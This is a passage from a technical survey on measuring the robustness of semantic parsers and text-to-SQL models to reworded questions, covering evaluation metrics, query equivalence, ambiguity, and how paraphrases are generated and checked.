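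A parser can do well on this test while being consistently wrong. In Ma and Wang's results, SyntaxSQLNet and GlobalGNN+Linking each changed their output on 3.2% of the test cases, but their accuracy on the ordinary Spider questions was 22.4% and 54.9%, respectively. SyntaxSQLNet also changed its output least often on the questions where it was least accurate. On the easy questions, it changed its output 5.2% of the time and was right on 41.9%, compared with 0.8% and 6.6% on the hardest questions.

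The extreme case is a system that ignores its input. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had language models fill in blanks, such as the network on which *Seinfeld* "premiered" or "originally aired". Their baseline, which always gave the most common answer for the type of fact in question, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent of the language models, gave the same answer to both phrasings in 61.1% of pairs and was 48.1% accurate. *GLARE* (2026) tested a fine-tuned language model that translates questions into SQL. The model's results agreed across paraphrases in 94.1% of tests, but a baseline made of hand-written text patterns reached 95.0%. The paper attributes the baseline's apparent robustness to "deafness to syntax".

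A system can answer consistently when a question is reworded and still be wrong, and its accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Because accuracy stayed about the same, the systems must have gained about as many correct answers as they lost.

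*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) defines "consistency" differently, as the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. The last row of the table above is consistent by this definition, although the parser produces two different wrong forms. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers compared the outputs themselves or only whether each was correct.

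### Four metrics

Huang and colleagues report four numbers for each parser, using exact match to decide what is correct.

Standard accuracy is the share of original test utterances that the parser gets right.

Perturbation accuracy is the share of perturbed utterances that it gets right, or n / |S_perturb(D)|, where n is the number of correct parses.

Robust accuracy is the same ratio computed on a smaller set, R_eval(D), which contains only the perturbed utterances whose originals the parser got right. This restriction adds the condition f(x) = y, which the definition lacks.

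The success rate of a black-box attack is the share of utterances in another subset, B_attack(D), that the parser gets wrong. This subset contains the perturbed utterances on which the parser's loss is higher than on the originals.

As an example of the first three, take 100 utterances with one rewording each. The parser gets 86 of the originals right. After rewording, it gets 64 of those 86 right, and 6 of the 14 it had got wrong.

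| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 64 | 22 | 86 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Standard accuracy is 86%, and perturbation accuracy is 70/100 = 70%. The parser is correct on both versions of 64 utterances, so robust accuracy is 64/86 = 74.4%. Srikanth and colleagues' measure, applied to each original and its rewording, gives 72%, because it also counts the 8 utterances that the parser got wrong both times. Invariance is between 64% and 72%, depending on how many of those 8 pairs have the same wrong output.

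Many researchers report only the fall in accuracy, which Dave and colleagues call the "robustness gap". Here the gap is 16 percentage points, but the parser lost 22 correct answers and gained 6, so the gap understates how many of its answers depended on the wording.

Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that robust accuracy measures the examples that the parser gets right before perturbation but wrong afterwards, which in this example would be 22 of 86, or 25.6%. Their formula counts the examples that the parser still gets right, which gives 74.4%. Zhuo and colleagues repeat both the formula and the mistake. They also replace exact match with execution accuracy, which is fairer to prompted models.

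*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a robustness test for text-to-SQL, measures "relative robustness accuracy", which is the number of questions a parser gets right both before and after perturbation divided by the number it gets right before. This is the same kind of ratio as robust accuracy, and *Dr.Spider* judges answers mainly by execution accuracy. Its "post-perturbation accuracy" corresponds to perturbation accuracy.

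Robust accuracy can make a weak parser look better than a stronger one. A second parser might get only 40 of the 100 original questions right, then get 38 of those right after rewording and none of the other 60. Its robust accuracy would be 95%, against 74.4% for the first parser, but it would answer only 38% of the reworded questions correctly, against 70% for the first. The two ratios are also computed on different questions, because each parser's R_eval covers only questions that parser already got right, and a weak parser's successes are likely to be the easy ones. A fair comparison needs standard or perturbation accuracy alongside robust accuracy.

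The attack success rate is the hardest of the four to interpret. The loss on an utterance is −log p(y | x), so it rises whenever the gold logical form becomes less probable. If a rewording lowers this probability from 0.86 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.15 to 0.51 and the example enters B_attack(D), but the parser may well still output y, in which case the attack fails. If the loss rises on 60 of the 100 rewordings and the parser gets 27 of those wrong, the success rate is 45%. Another parser's loss would rise on a different set of rewordings, so again the denominators differ. The name is also a little misleading, because a black-box attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas computing the loss requires the probability that the parser gives to the gold logical form.

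### Average case and worst case

A robust parser, as Huang and colleagues describe it, is invariant to *all* meaning-preserving perturbations of x. That is a worst-case standard, because one bad rewording is enough to break it. Their accuracy figures are averages over rewordings. For an utterance with k rewordings x̂₁ to x̂ₖ, the two standards are

average case = (1/k) × Σ 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = y]

worst case = 1 if f(x̂ᵢ) = y for every i, and 0 otherwise

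The gap between the average and worst-case scores grows quickly with k, the number of rewordings in a set. If a parser has a 90% chance of parsing each rewording correctly, and the rewordings are independent, it parses all five in a set correctly with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The average score is therefore 90% and the worst-case score is 59%. With ten rewordings, the average stays at 90% but the worst-case score falls to 35%.

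Real failures are not independent, because some questions are fragile under almost any rewording and others under none. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured failure rates on factual questions using a paraphrasing model they had trained to find rewordings that cause errors. Of the questions from one dataset that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it failed on 9.8% when given a single paraphrase and on 25.3% when given five and counted as failing if it got any of them wrong. The second figure would have been about 40% if failures had been independent, and 9.8% if GPT-5 had failed on exactly the same questions under every paraphrase.

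The two standards can also respond differently to training. The same researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on paraphrased questions and tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4%. The share of questions the model answered correctly in every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Training had improved the model's consistency more than its knowledge. The researchers call the all-paraphrases figure "robust accuracy", a term Huang and colleagues use differently.

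For text-to-SQL, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, take the average approach. They generate ten questions for each gold query and report the difference between accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on the new ones. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, take the worst-case approach. They start with the questions that a model gets right and search for a change to the question or the schema that keeps the correct result but makes the model fail. The search stops at the first success. If D is the set of questions the model first got right and D_exposed the part of it for which the search succeeds, their score is

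VER = |D_exposed| / |D|

The vulnerability exposure rate (VER) depends on the strength of the search as well as on the model. On BIRD questions that Gemma-3 had answered correctly, a search that used a fixed list of known weaknesses found failures on 54.1%, and a search that added to its list found failures on 84.5%. If the checks on meaning are sound, such a figure is a lower bound, since a better search might find more failures. However, random errors can inflate it. A model that gives the right query on 90% of runs, whatever the wording, would fail at least once in five attempts 41% of the time.

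An average score also depends on how much each rewording counts, which the definition leaves open because S_perturb is only a set. Huang and colleagues average in two ways, over all perturbed utterances together and over the six kinds of edit with equal weight. A plain encoder-decoder parser on GeoQuery had a perturbation accuracy of 72.6% by the first method and 64.1% by the second. Neither set of weights reflects how often people phrase questions in these ways.

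In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a paper on images, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) consider the average case too brittle and the worst case too conservative. They propose a middle course, which is to require robustness to most perturbations. For a parser, one might count a question as passed if the parser gets at least nine of its ten rewordings right. If the parser had an independent 90% chance of getting each rewording right, 74% of questions would pass, compared with 35% under the worst-case rule, which requires all ten to be right.

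The choice between average and worst-case accuracy depends on who asks the questions. Someone who asks a question once has roughly the average chance of a correct answer, provided that the test's rewordings resemble real ones. The worst case matters more if an attacker can choose the words, or if many people in a company word the same question differently and expect the same answer.

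## When two questions count as having the same meaning

### Four meanings of the equals sign

Huang and colleagues' definition rests on the condition o(x̂) = y, but they do not define "equal". The same gap affects f(x̂) ≠ y, the test for a parser's error. Two logical forms could be equal in any of these senses, from strictest to loosest:

1. They are identical, token for token.
2. They are logically equivalent, which means that they return the same result whatever data the tables hold.
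3. They return the same result on every database that the schema allows, given its data types, its keys and its rules about missing values.
4. They return the same result on one particular database.

Each relation implies the ones below it. The pairs in this table satisfy one relation but fail the next stricter one:

| Satisfied | Failed | One query | The other query |
|---|---|---|---|
| logically equivalent | identical | `HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` | `HAVING COUNT(*) != 1` |
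| same on every allowed database | logically equivalent | `WHERE density > 110` | `WHERE density >= 111` |
| same on this database | same on every allowed database | `WHERE density > 100` | `WHERE population > 1000000` |

The top pair comes from Zhong and colleagues. In a query that groups rows, every group has at least one row, so "not one" and "more than one" are equivalent. The two conditions in the middle pair are equivalent only if the density column stores whole numbers, because a density of 110.5 would satisfy one but not the other. Both members of the bottom pair select New Jersey and Texas from the three-state toy table, but their results differ if the table also includes Arizona, which has about 7 million people at 63 per square mile.

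Whether two queries are equivalent can depend on keys and missing values. Zhong and colleagues give `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(state)` as an equivalent pair, but `COUNT(state)` skips rows with no state, so the two agree only if every row has one. Another of their pairs adds an unnecessary join to a second table, which is harmless only if each row has exactly one match there. Their two queries for the latest transcript date differ on an empty table, where the one that sorts the dates returns no rows and the one that selects the maximum returns one row with a missing value.

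Token-for-token identity is too strict for either use of the equals sign. The file *atis test*, a copy of the ATIS test questions with placeholders for names, contains two requests for the airports in three states. One gold form lists the states in the order of the request and the other in reverse, so even an ideal parser could only guess the order. Agreement on one database is too loose, because a wrong query can match by chance. The third relation avoids both problems and is the natural reading of "the same logical form is still correct".

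The choice changes which outputs count as adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues mark outputs by exact match, while Safarzadeh and colleagues mark them by their results on one database, so the same output for the same reworded question could be wrong in one study and correct in the other.

### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

Zhong and colleagues note that SQL query equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly decide for every pair of queries whether they return the same result on every database. The standard argument turns a question about computer programs into one about queries.

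A table can record the run of any program P, with one row for each memory cell at each step. A SQL query can check whether such a record is complete and correct by comparing neighbouring rows. It confirms that the first step matches P's starting state, that every later step follows from the one before by P's rules, and that P stops at the last step. Let Q be a query that returns one row if the record passes and nothing otherwise, and let E be a query that never returns anything, such as `SELECT 1 WHERE 1 = 0`.

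- If P eventually stops, its record is a finite table. Q returns a row for that table, so Q and E are not equivalent.
- If P runs forever, no finite table is a complete record. Q never returns anything, so Q and E are equivalent.

A program that could decide equivalence could therefore decide whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

If two queries differ, a search through larger and larger databases will eventually find one on which they return different results, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends. Computer scientists have built programs that prove equivalence for restricted kinds of query. Zhong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that these programs could not handle sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers, which text-to-SQL systems often need.

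### Testing queries on many databases

Zhong and colleagues approximate equivalence by testing queries on databases chosen to expose wrong ones. For each gold query, they create "neighbours", which are copies with one change, such as a different comparison, column or number, or a missing clause. They then generate random databases that follow the schema's data types and the links between its tables, and that include values from the gold query and values close to them. They add a database to the test suite if the gold query and a neighbour return different results on it, and no database already in the suite distinguishes those two queries. A predicted query passes if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the suite.

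Suppose the gold query selects states `WHERE density >= 110`. The toy table distinguishes this query from its neighbour `> 110` because Texas has a density of exactly 110. The table can't distinguish it from `>= 109` because no state has a density of 109. Random values would rarely include 109, so the method adds such values deliberately.

On Spider, each gold query had 94 neighbours on average. The databases supplied with the questions failed to distinguish 5% of these neighbours from the gold query. With 1,000 random databases for each schema, the figure fell below 1%, and most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the gold query. The finished suites averaged 42 databases per query. Zhong and colleagues also checked 100 predictions by hand that passed the suite but failed clause matching, and found all 100 equivalent to the gold query.

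A query can pass a suite and still differ in meaning from the gold query. One neighbour query selected dogs "at or below" the average age instead of "below" it, and it passed because no random database contained a dog of exactly average age. The suite is built around the gold query, so it can also miss an oddity that occurs only in the prediction.

A suite can also be too strict. Zhong and colleagues describe a database of basketball results with a column `A_wins` and a column for each team's score. Anyone who knows the game will treat `A_wins` and `scoreA > scoreB` as the same condition, but a random database can contain a game that team A wins with the lower score, because the schema doesn't rule it out. Whether it is sensible to compare queries on "every possible database" therefore depends on which constraints someone has written down.

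*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generates test data from the question and the schema instead of the gold query. A language model picks the relevant tables and columns and fills them with rows. A further step scores the data for consistency and relevance, and can send it back for up to three rounds. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the gold result on both the original database and the new one. The accuracy of ten systems fell by roughly 3 to 14 percentage points, and C3 and Graphix swapped ranks on Spider.

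Wrong queries may not account for all of that drop. Adding a second condition can only lower a score, and generated data that breaks the schema's rules can make two queries return different results even if they agree on every valid database. Some of the new databases are also weak tests. For about 18% of BIRD questions, the gold query returned nothing on the generated data, and many wrong queries would return nothing too.

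### Synonyms in English and synonyms for a schema

People who check rewordings compare questions, not queries, and they often use a looser standard of sameness. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy explain that the logical definition of a paraphrase requires strict equivalence, while linguists also accept approximate equivalents, or "quasi-paraphrases". Bhagat and Hovy list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases. A quasi-paraphrase can be good English and still need a different query from the original question.

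Conversely, two questions can differ in ordinary meaning but need the same query, because the database does not record the difference. Two questions can be called the same relative to a schema if their correct queries return the same result on every database that the schema allows. Synonymous questions should meet this condition, but so will many pairs that are not synonymous.

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces Spider-Syn, a version of Spider made by replacing words in the questions. The replacements are meant to keep the meaning the same relative to the database schema. Gan, Chen and colleagues say that a new question may not mean exactly what the old one did, and promise only that the SQL stays correct. "Number" and "code" are not synonyms, but "flight number" and "flight code" can be in an aviation database.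 "Country" can often replace "nationality", but not where the database has a separate column for a person's country of birth. In one database, "city" can replace "location" because the column called "location" holds only the names of cities.

For ATIS, the annotators set such equivalences in advance. Their rulebook, *Interpreting ATIS Queries re the Database* (1994), defines both an "overnight" flight and a "red eye" as one that takes off between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. and lands between 5 a.m. and noon. A flight "between" two cities is a flight from the first to the second. "Before" a given time excludes that time, but "arriving by" includes it. Ordinary English is less exact on all these points, so a parser can learn them only from the rules or the training data.

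### Four published rewordings

Researchers have presented each of these pairs as having the same meaning or the same correct query:

| Original | Reworded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| teachers "whose hometown is not" a certain place | teachers "who were not born in" that place | Chang and colleagues |
| "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" | "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights" | Chang and colleagues |
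| "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" | the same question with "puppy" for "dog" | Gan and colleagues |
| the number of countries in each continent, with the continent's id and name | "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" | Safarzadeh and colleagues |

The two questions in the hometown pair have the same meaning only relative to the schema. Someone born in Leeds may call York their hometown, but if the table has a hometown column and no birthplace column, the same query is the only sensible one for both questions. If the table also had a birthplace column, the reworded question would need a different query.

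The two airline questions do not have the same meaning under any of the four relations between queries, because the original asks for a list of airlines and the rewording asks how many there are. Chang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate replacing "10" with "ten", and they kept it after removing paraphrases that had changed the meaning. A parser that counted the airlines would answer the reworded question correctly but be marked wrong, because its query would be compared with the gold query for the original question.

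"Puppy" is harder to judge. Gan and colleagues argue that the query should still look for `dog`, because the database has no pet type called "puppy". That is a reasonable guess at what a user wants if they don't know how the table is organised. But a puppy is a young dog, and Spider's table of pets also records each pet's age, so a parser that added an age limit would follow the question more closely than the gold query does. The case is unusual for Spider-Syn, where only 27 of the 5,672 changed questions involve a value stored in the database. Nearly all the others change the name of a table or column.

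The rewording in the last pair leaves out the three columns that the original names. A query that returns each continent's name and number of countries is a good answer to a question about "distribution", but it doesn't match the gold result, which also includes the continent's id. Safarzadeh and colleagues cite this pair as an example of a change in grammar "despite semantic equivalence". In a clearer loss of meaning from their appendix, the original question asks for the maker of the car produced in the earliest year and also for the year, but none of the five rewordings printed beside it asks for the year.

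These examples show that when accuracy falls after rewording, some of the answers marked wrong may be correct answers to a question whose meaning has changed. They do not show how common such problems are.

### What counts as an error when the gold form is incomplete

The ATIS request for "the nonstop flight and fare" raises a different problem, because its gold form omits the fare. When Huang and colleagues repeated the word "from" in the request, all three parsers produced the gold form's conditions plus one about the fare, `(= (fare $0) $1)`.

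The gold form in *atis test* also lacks the fare, so the omission is not a misprint in the paper. This form is the same as the one for a neighbouring request for nonstop flights that doesn't mention fares. At least four other requests in the file are for flights with fares, and their gold forms all include the condition that the parsers added. The parsers were following the dataset's usual pattern, and this gold form is an exception.

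Whether the output is an error depends on the standard:

- By exact match it is wrong, because it contains an extra condition.
- By execution it is right on any database in which all these flights have fares. Both forms return flights, and the added condition requires only that each flight has some fare, `$1`.
- By the annotators' own rules, both forms are incomplete. The rulebook says that a request for flights "with their fares" needs both in the answer, so two flights with three fares each should produce six rows. Neither form returns a fare.

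There is also little reason to blame the repeated "from", because Huang and colleagues show the parsers' output only for the edited request. A parser that had learned to add a fare condition whenever the word "fare" appears would also have added one for the original request and failed to match the gold form there.

Another example in the same table has a similar fault. The printed question is "what is the lowest point in mississippi", but the gold form returns the places where that point lies, as if the question had begun with "where". After a reordering that left "the lowest point in mississippi" intact, two of the three parsers returned the lowest point itself. Exact match counts this output as a failure, although it answers the printed question. In cases like these, f(x̂) ≠ y shows only that the parser's output differs from the gold form. Someone has to check that y is correct for both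 x and x̂ before calling the output an error.

### Questions with more than one correct query

The notation o(x̂) = y also assumes that every question has one correct logical form, up to equivalence. An ambiguous question has several, so o is not a function that returns a single form. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, replace it with a function that maps a question to a set of queries, no two of which are equivalent. A question is ambiguous if its set has at least two members. Their dataset has 1,277 such questions, of three kinds:

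- Scope: "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all the gyms share.
- Attachment: a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract" may apply the contract to both groups or only to the editors.
- Vagueness: a question about who issued a financial product may mean the bank, the branch or both.

Saparina and Lapata call two queries non-equivalent if they produce different results on the given database. If every screenwriter in the table has a work-for-hire contract, both readings of the attachment example return the same people, so the question is not ambiguous by this definition. Under the ATIS rulebook, however, a question is ambiguous if its readings need distinct SQL, even if the answers agree. The ATIS rule is safer for a robustness test, because a question should not become ambiguous when someone adds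 a row.

AmbiQT, a 2023 benchmark, creates ambiguity by changing the schema. According to *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), it adds redundant parts to Spider's databases, such as a column with a synonymous name or a table of precomputed totals, so that one question fits several queries. Saparina and Lapata object that a "Scriptwriters" table with the same content as the existing "Screenwriters" table is unrealistic. Such a copy would not make the question ambiguous by their own definition, since both tables give the same result.

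Models in 2024 rarely accounted for ambiguity. The best of the six that Saparina and Lapata tested, Llama 3 70B, was instructed to give a query for every reading, but it produced 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and covered every reading for 1.9% of them. Its output also strongly favored certain readings. When it got an attachment question right, it applied the modifying phrase to both groups more than 97% of the time.

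Ambiguity matters for adversarial examples because rewording a question can switch a parser from one reading to another. Let R(x) be the set of correct queries for a question x, and suppose it contains y₁ and y₂ but the dataset records only y₁. If the parser outputs y₁ for the original and y₂ for a rewording that is ambiguous in the same way, the usual test counts the rewording as an adversarial example. The parser's inconsistency may annoy users, but both outputs are correct.

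A rewording can also remove the ambiguity. "Which activities do all the gyms have in common?" has only one of the two original readings. If "meaning-preserving" requires only that the recorded query is still correct, y₁ ∈ R(x̂), this rewording qualifies whenever y₁ is the query for shared activities. If the two questions must have exactly the same readings, R(x̂) = R(x), it doesn't qualify. The looser condition is enough for scoring the parser's output, provided that any query in R(x̂) is accepted. The stricter one suits a test that compares the outputs for the two questions directly.

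### Accepting several answers, asking the user or leaving the question out

The ATIS annotators accepted several answers to a question, writing a reference query for every reasonable reading. They used the earlier conversation to rule some readings out, and treated a question with more than six readings as "hopelessly vague". They also distinguished a minimal answer, with the information a system had to return, from a maximal answer, with the extra columns it could include. That distinction would help with the "distribution of countries", since the name and the number could be required and the id optional. Saparina and Lapata's definition of ambiguity leaves out uncertainty about columns. If a test accepts several answers, a parser can switch readings with every rewording without losing points, unless the test also checks for consistency.

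Asking the user is closer to what a human analyst would do. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests this approach on BIRD-Interact, a collection of ambiguous text-to-SQL tasks, with a simulated user who answers the model's questions. It keeps a task only if the model writes correct SQL when told what every marked ambiguity means. If the model then fails a task that was kept, it probably didn't ask the right question.

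If a model can ask for clarification, a test needs to score separately whether it knows when to ask and whether its answers stay correct. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about spreadsheets and other tables. It measures whether models refuse or ask for clarification when the data cannot support an answer, and whether they keep a correct answer when the same data appears in another form. GPT-5.5 was best at refusing or asking, though it scored only 24% on one measure, while Claude-Sonnet-5 was best at keeping its answers. A robustness score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows when a question needs clarifying.

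The simplest choice is to leave out ambiguous questions, as Spider's creators tried to do. Gan and colleagues likewise avoided synonyms that would make a question ambiguous in its database. *ARCS* (2026) objects that the assumption of one intent and one gold query rarely holds in practice, especially when users do not know the subject well. Saparina and Lapata cite an analysis that traced more than half of one parser's failures to ambiguity, so leaving these questions out could make a parser look much better than its users would find it. Exclusion is still the best choice for the narrower question of whether a change of wording alone can make a parser fail, because every remaining question has one correct answer and a switch to a different answer is an error.

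## Making perturbations and checking that they kept the meaning

Writing rewordings by hand is slow, so most researchers generate them with a program and then discard any that change which query is correct. If a faulty rewording gets through this check, the scorer compares the parser's answer with the wrong query.

### Editing single words

Huang and colleagues used simple programs that insert a function word at a random position in the utterance, delete one at random, or randomly swap one for another. One such swap changed "in population" to "among population". The programs do not account for the word's role in the sentence.

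Nouns, verbs and adjectives could not be replaced at random, because a random noun nearly always changes the question. Huang and colleagues instead used ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, to generate the most likely replacements for each of these words. A likely replacement can still change the meaning, since "smallest" fits the gap in "the state with the ___ population density" as well as "largest" does. They therefore scored every edited utterance with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors and measures how close they are, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

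Programs can generate typos by swapping, dropping or doubling letters. The typo generator in *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a toolkit of 68 text edits, also imitates slips to neighbouring keys, common misspellings and words run together. Readers can usually recover a misspelled word from its context. Changing digits is riskier, because if 1980 becomes 1890 in a question about films, nothing in the question shows that the writer meant 1980.

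### Rewriting the whole sentence

Back-translation means translating an utterance into another language and then back into English. Huang and colleagues used Google's translation service with Russian, French and Japanese, and kept whichever of the three results Sentence-BERT scored highest. One request in the Jobs dataset, "list job using sql", became "what kind of work do you have with sql". On a strict reading, the new version is arguably a request for kinds of work rather than for a list of jobs. According to Tran, the wording changes more when the other language is more distant from English.

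For reordering, Huang and colleagues used SOW-REAP, a model that rearranges the parts of a sentence, and again used Sentence-BERT to pick the best results. They write that the reordered sentences have the same words as the originals, but in one of their examples, "what is the lowest point in mississippi" became "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi", with a meaningless token added and the question word missing.

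Newer studies generate paraphrases with a large language model. *SQLStructEval* (2026) prompts the model to preserve the requested attributes, filters, comparison operators, ordering and limits, and not to make the question more ambiguous. The researchers then checked the paraphrases by hand against a similar list. Such a list is more useful than a general request for "the same meaning" because nearly every item corresponds to a part of the SQL query.

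Another approach, used by Safarzadeh and colleagues, is to give the language model the gold query and the schema and have it write questions to match. The query specifies whether a comparison is `>=` or `>` and which column the question is about. Safarzadeh and colleagues expect a parser to be more accurate on these questions than on the originals, on average, because their wording is closer to the schema.

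This method reproduces any fault in the gold query. For example, the gold query for the ATIS request about "the nonstop flight and fare" is incomplete, so a model given that query would write a question about nonstop flights only.

Models also make mistakes when they turn SQL into English. In *SPFT-SQL*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write questions for 200 Spider queries from the SQL alone. Human judges found 113 of them (56.5%) consistent with the original questions. After several rounds of fine-tuning, the figure was 187 (93.5%).

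During fine-tuning, a text-to-SQL model turned each generated question back into SQL, and the question went into the next round's training data only if the new SQL returned the same result as the original query. This round-trip check is a sensible way to clean training data, but it would ruin a robustness test. If the parser under test were used for the check, every question it got wrong would be removed, including all the adversarial examples. Using a different parser would help, but the check would still remove questions that are hard for both.

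### Three crowd workers and a majority vote

Huang and colleagues had people check three of their six kinds of edit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw the original and the edited utterance and chose "the same", "different" or "not sure". Three workers judged each pair, and the edit stayed in the test set if at least two chose "the same". The filter kept 83% of the substitutions of ordinary words, 82% of the back-translations and 61% of the reorderings.

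The paper does not report how often the workers agreed, but a rough calculation shows how well such a vote can work. Suppose that each worker judges a pair correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 0.896 for p = 0.8. If g is the share of edits that really kept the meaning, the filter keeps a share of 0.896g + 0.104(1 − g). For reorderings this equals 0.61, so g is about 0.64, and about 6% of the reorderings that passed are faulty. For the other two kinds of edit, the same calculation gives about 1%.

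Real workers' errors are probably not independent. All three workers may overlook a change from "more than" to "at least", and none of them saw the logical form that would have shown why the change mattered. At least two workers must also have accepted "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi". *SPENCE* (2026) gives its annotators a middle label, "partially equivalent", for paraphrases that shift or omit part of the meaning.

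### The function words that nobody checked

Huang and colleagues did not have the function-word edits checked, on the grounds that such edits "rarely alter meanings". This is reasonable for "the" and "is". It is much less so for flight requests, where "from" and "to" are function words and each has its own condition in the logical form, such as `(from $0 toronto:ci)`. Their effect is easiest to see in a short, invented request, "flights to toronto before noon":

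| Edit | Result | Effect on the logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "the" | flights to the toronto before noon | none |
| Delete "to" | flights toronto before noon | the direction is unknown |
| Replace "to" with "from" | flights from toronto before noon | the direction is reversed |
| Replace "before" with "after" | flights to toronto after noon | the comparison is reversed |
| Insert "or" | flights to toronto or before noon | one condition is enough instead of both |

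A program that picks from a long list of function words will rarely replace a word with its opposite. It is more likely to produce something like "flights she toronto before noon", which is no better for the test because a reader can't tell whether the flights go to Toronto or leave it. Requests that name two cities are less easily made ambiguous. For example, "toronto to st. petersburg" is clear without "from".

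The Jobs dataset has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues quote a question from it that asks for programming jobs and ends "and not related with AI". Most lists of function words include "not", and deleting it here reverses the last condition. Tran's program for dropping common words keeps question words, negations and logical words, but Huang and colleagues describe no such safeguard.

They do acknowledge the problem elsewhere in the paper. They used all six kinds of edit to make extra training examples, did not have people check them, and report that a significant number had changed meaning.

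### Dr.Spider's crowd workers, language model and reviewers

Chang and colleagues checked their rewordings more thoroughly when they built Dr.Spider. They first asked crowd workers for five paraphrases of each of 100 Spider questions. The workers saw a short description of the database instead of its schema, so that they would not copy the column names. The researchers also told them not to omit information and showed them two unacceptable paraphrases, one of which asked for an airline's "details" instead of its abbreviation. Even so, only 270 of the 500 paraphrases (54%) kept the facts of the original question.

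This result is worrying for Huang and colleagues' filter, which relied on workers from the same site to notice changes in meaning. But the two error rates may not be close, because noticing a change is a different task from avoiding one, and GeoQuery's questions are mostly short.

Chang and colleagues sorted the 270 good paraphrases into nine categories. Eight categories involve words that correspond to a specific part of the query. In one of these, the paraphrase names a value but not its column, as when "students who do not own cats as pets" becomes "students who don't own cats". The ninth category covers all other rewordings and serves as a control.

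They then used OPT, a language model with 66 billion parameters, to write more paraphrases of each kind. The prompt contained an instruction for the category, five question-paraphrase pairs from the workers, a new question, and the parts of its gold query whose wording the model had to change. The model wrote 20 paraphrases per question and explained each change.

Two automatic filters reduced these paraphrases to at most five per question. The first, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, removed paraphrases that had changed the facts. The second, a set of rules, looked for phrases associated with each SQL keyword and removed paraphrases from the wrong category. The paper's list of these phrases wrongly pairs "at most" with `>=` and "at least" with `<=`. This may only be a misprint, since examples elsewhere in the paper pair them correctly.

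Three people who knew SQL reviewed the remaining paraphrases and could see the gold query as they did so. They accepted 63% as factual and in the right category. The rejects included "Which songs have titles and singers?" as a paraphrase of a request for song titles and singer names. Chang and colleagues compare the 63% with the crowd workers' 54% and conclude that their method works well. The comparison favours the model because the filters had already removed its worst paraphrases, although its paraphrases also had to match a category. It is more telling that 37% of the paraphrases failed the human review after passing both filters.

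The reviewers did not always agree. All three judged the same 5% of the data, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.61. Kappa compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ that would arise by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

If each reviewer accepts 63% of paraphrases, two of them would agree by chance 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). A kappa of 0.61 then means they agreed on about 82% of paraphrases. If reviewers made errors independently, and were as likely to accept a faulty paraphrase as to reject a good one, each was wrong about 10% of the time. Among paraphrases that only one person reviewed, about 5% of those accepted would then be faulty. The true share may be higher, because reviewers can make the same mistake. The team's experts had already accepted the crowd paraphrase that asks for the number of airlines instead of a list of them.

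Chang and colleagues also had crowd workers rate clarity and fluency from 1 to 3. The generated paraphrases averaged 2.6 for clarity and 2.7 for fluency, almost the same as the original Spider questions. These ratings show that the paraphrases read like ordinary questions, but they don't measure whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

### Stricter checks and fewer successful attacks

The effect of such checks can be large. Morris and colleagues distinguish four constraints that an attacker may have to respect:

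- semantics: the meaning stays the same
- grammaticality: the edit adds no grammatical errors
- overlap: the text stays close to the original, letter by letter
- non-suspicion: a reader does not notice that someone has altered the text

A test of semantic parsers needs perturbations that preserve meaning. They may deliberately be ungrammatical, like Huang and colleagues' insertions, and free paraphrases don't have to overlap with the original wording. Non-suspicion matters mainly when an attacker wants to get past a human reader.

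Morris and colleagues studied two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which keep replacing words until the classifier's output changes. Human raters scored how well the edited texts kept the meaning, and both attacks fell below the researchers' minimum of 4 out of 5. In one film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's edited texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

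They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It searches the same way, but adds the grammar checker and raises the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. They chose these limits by asking people which edits kept the meaning. The first three datasets below contain reviews, and the other two contain pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether one follows from the other.

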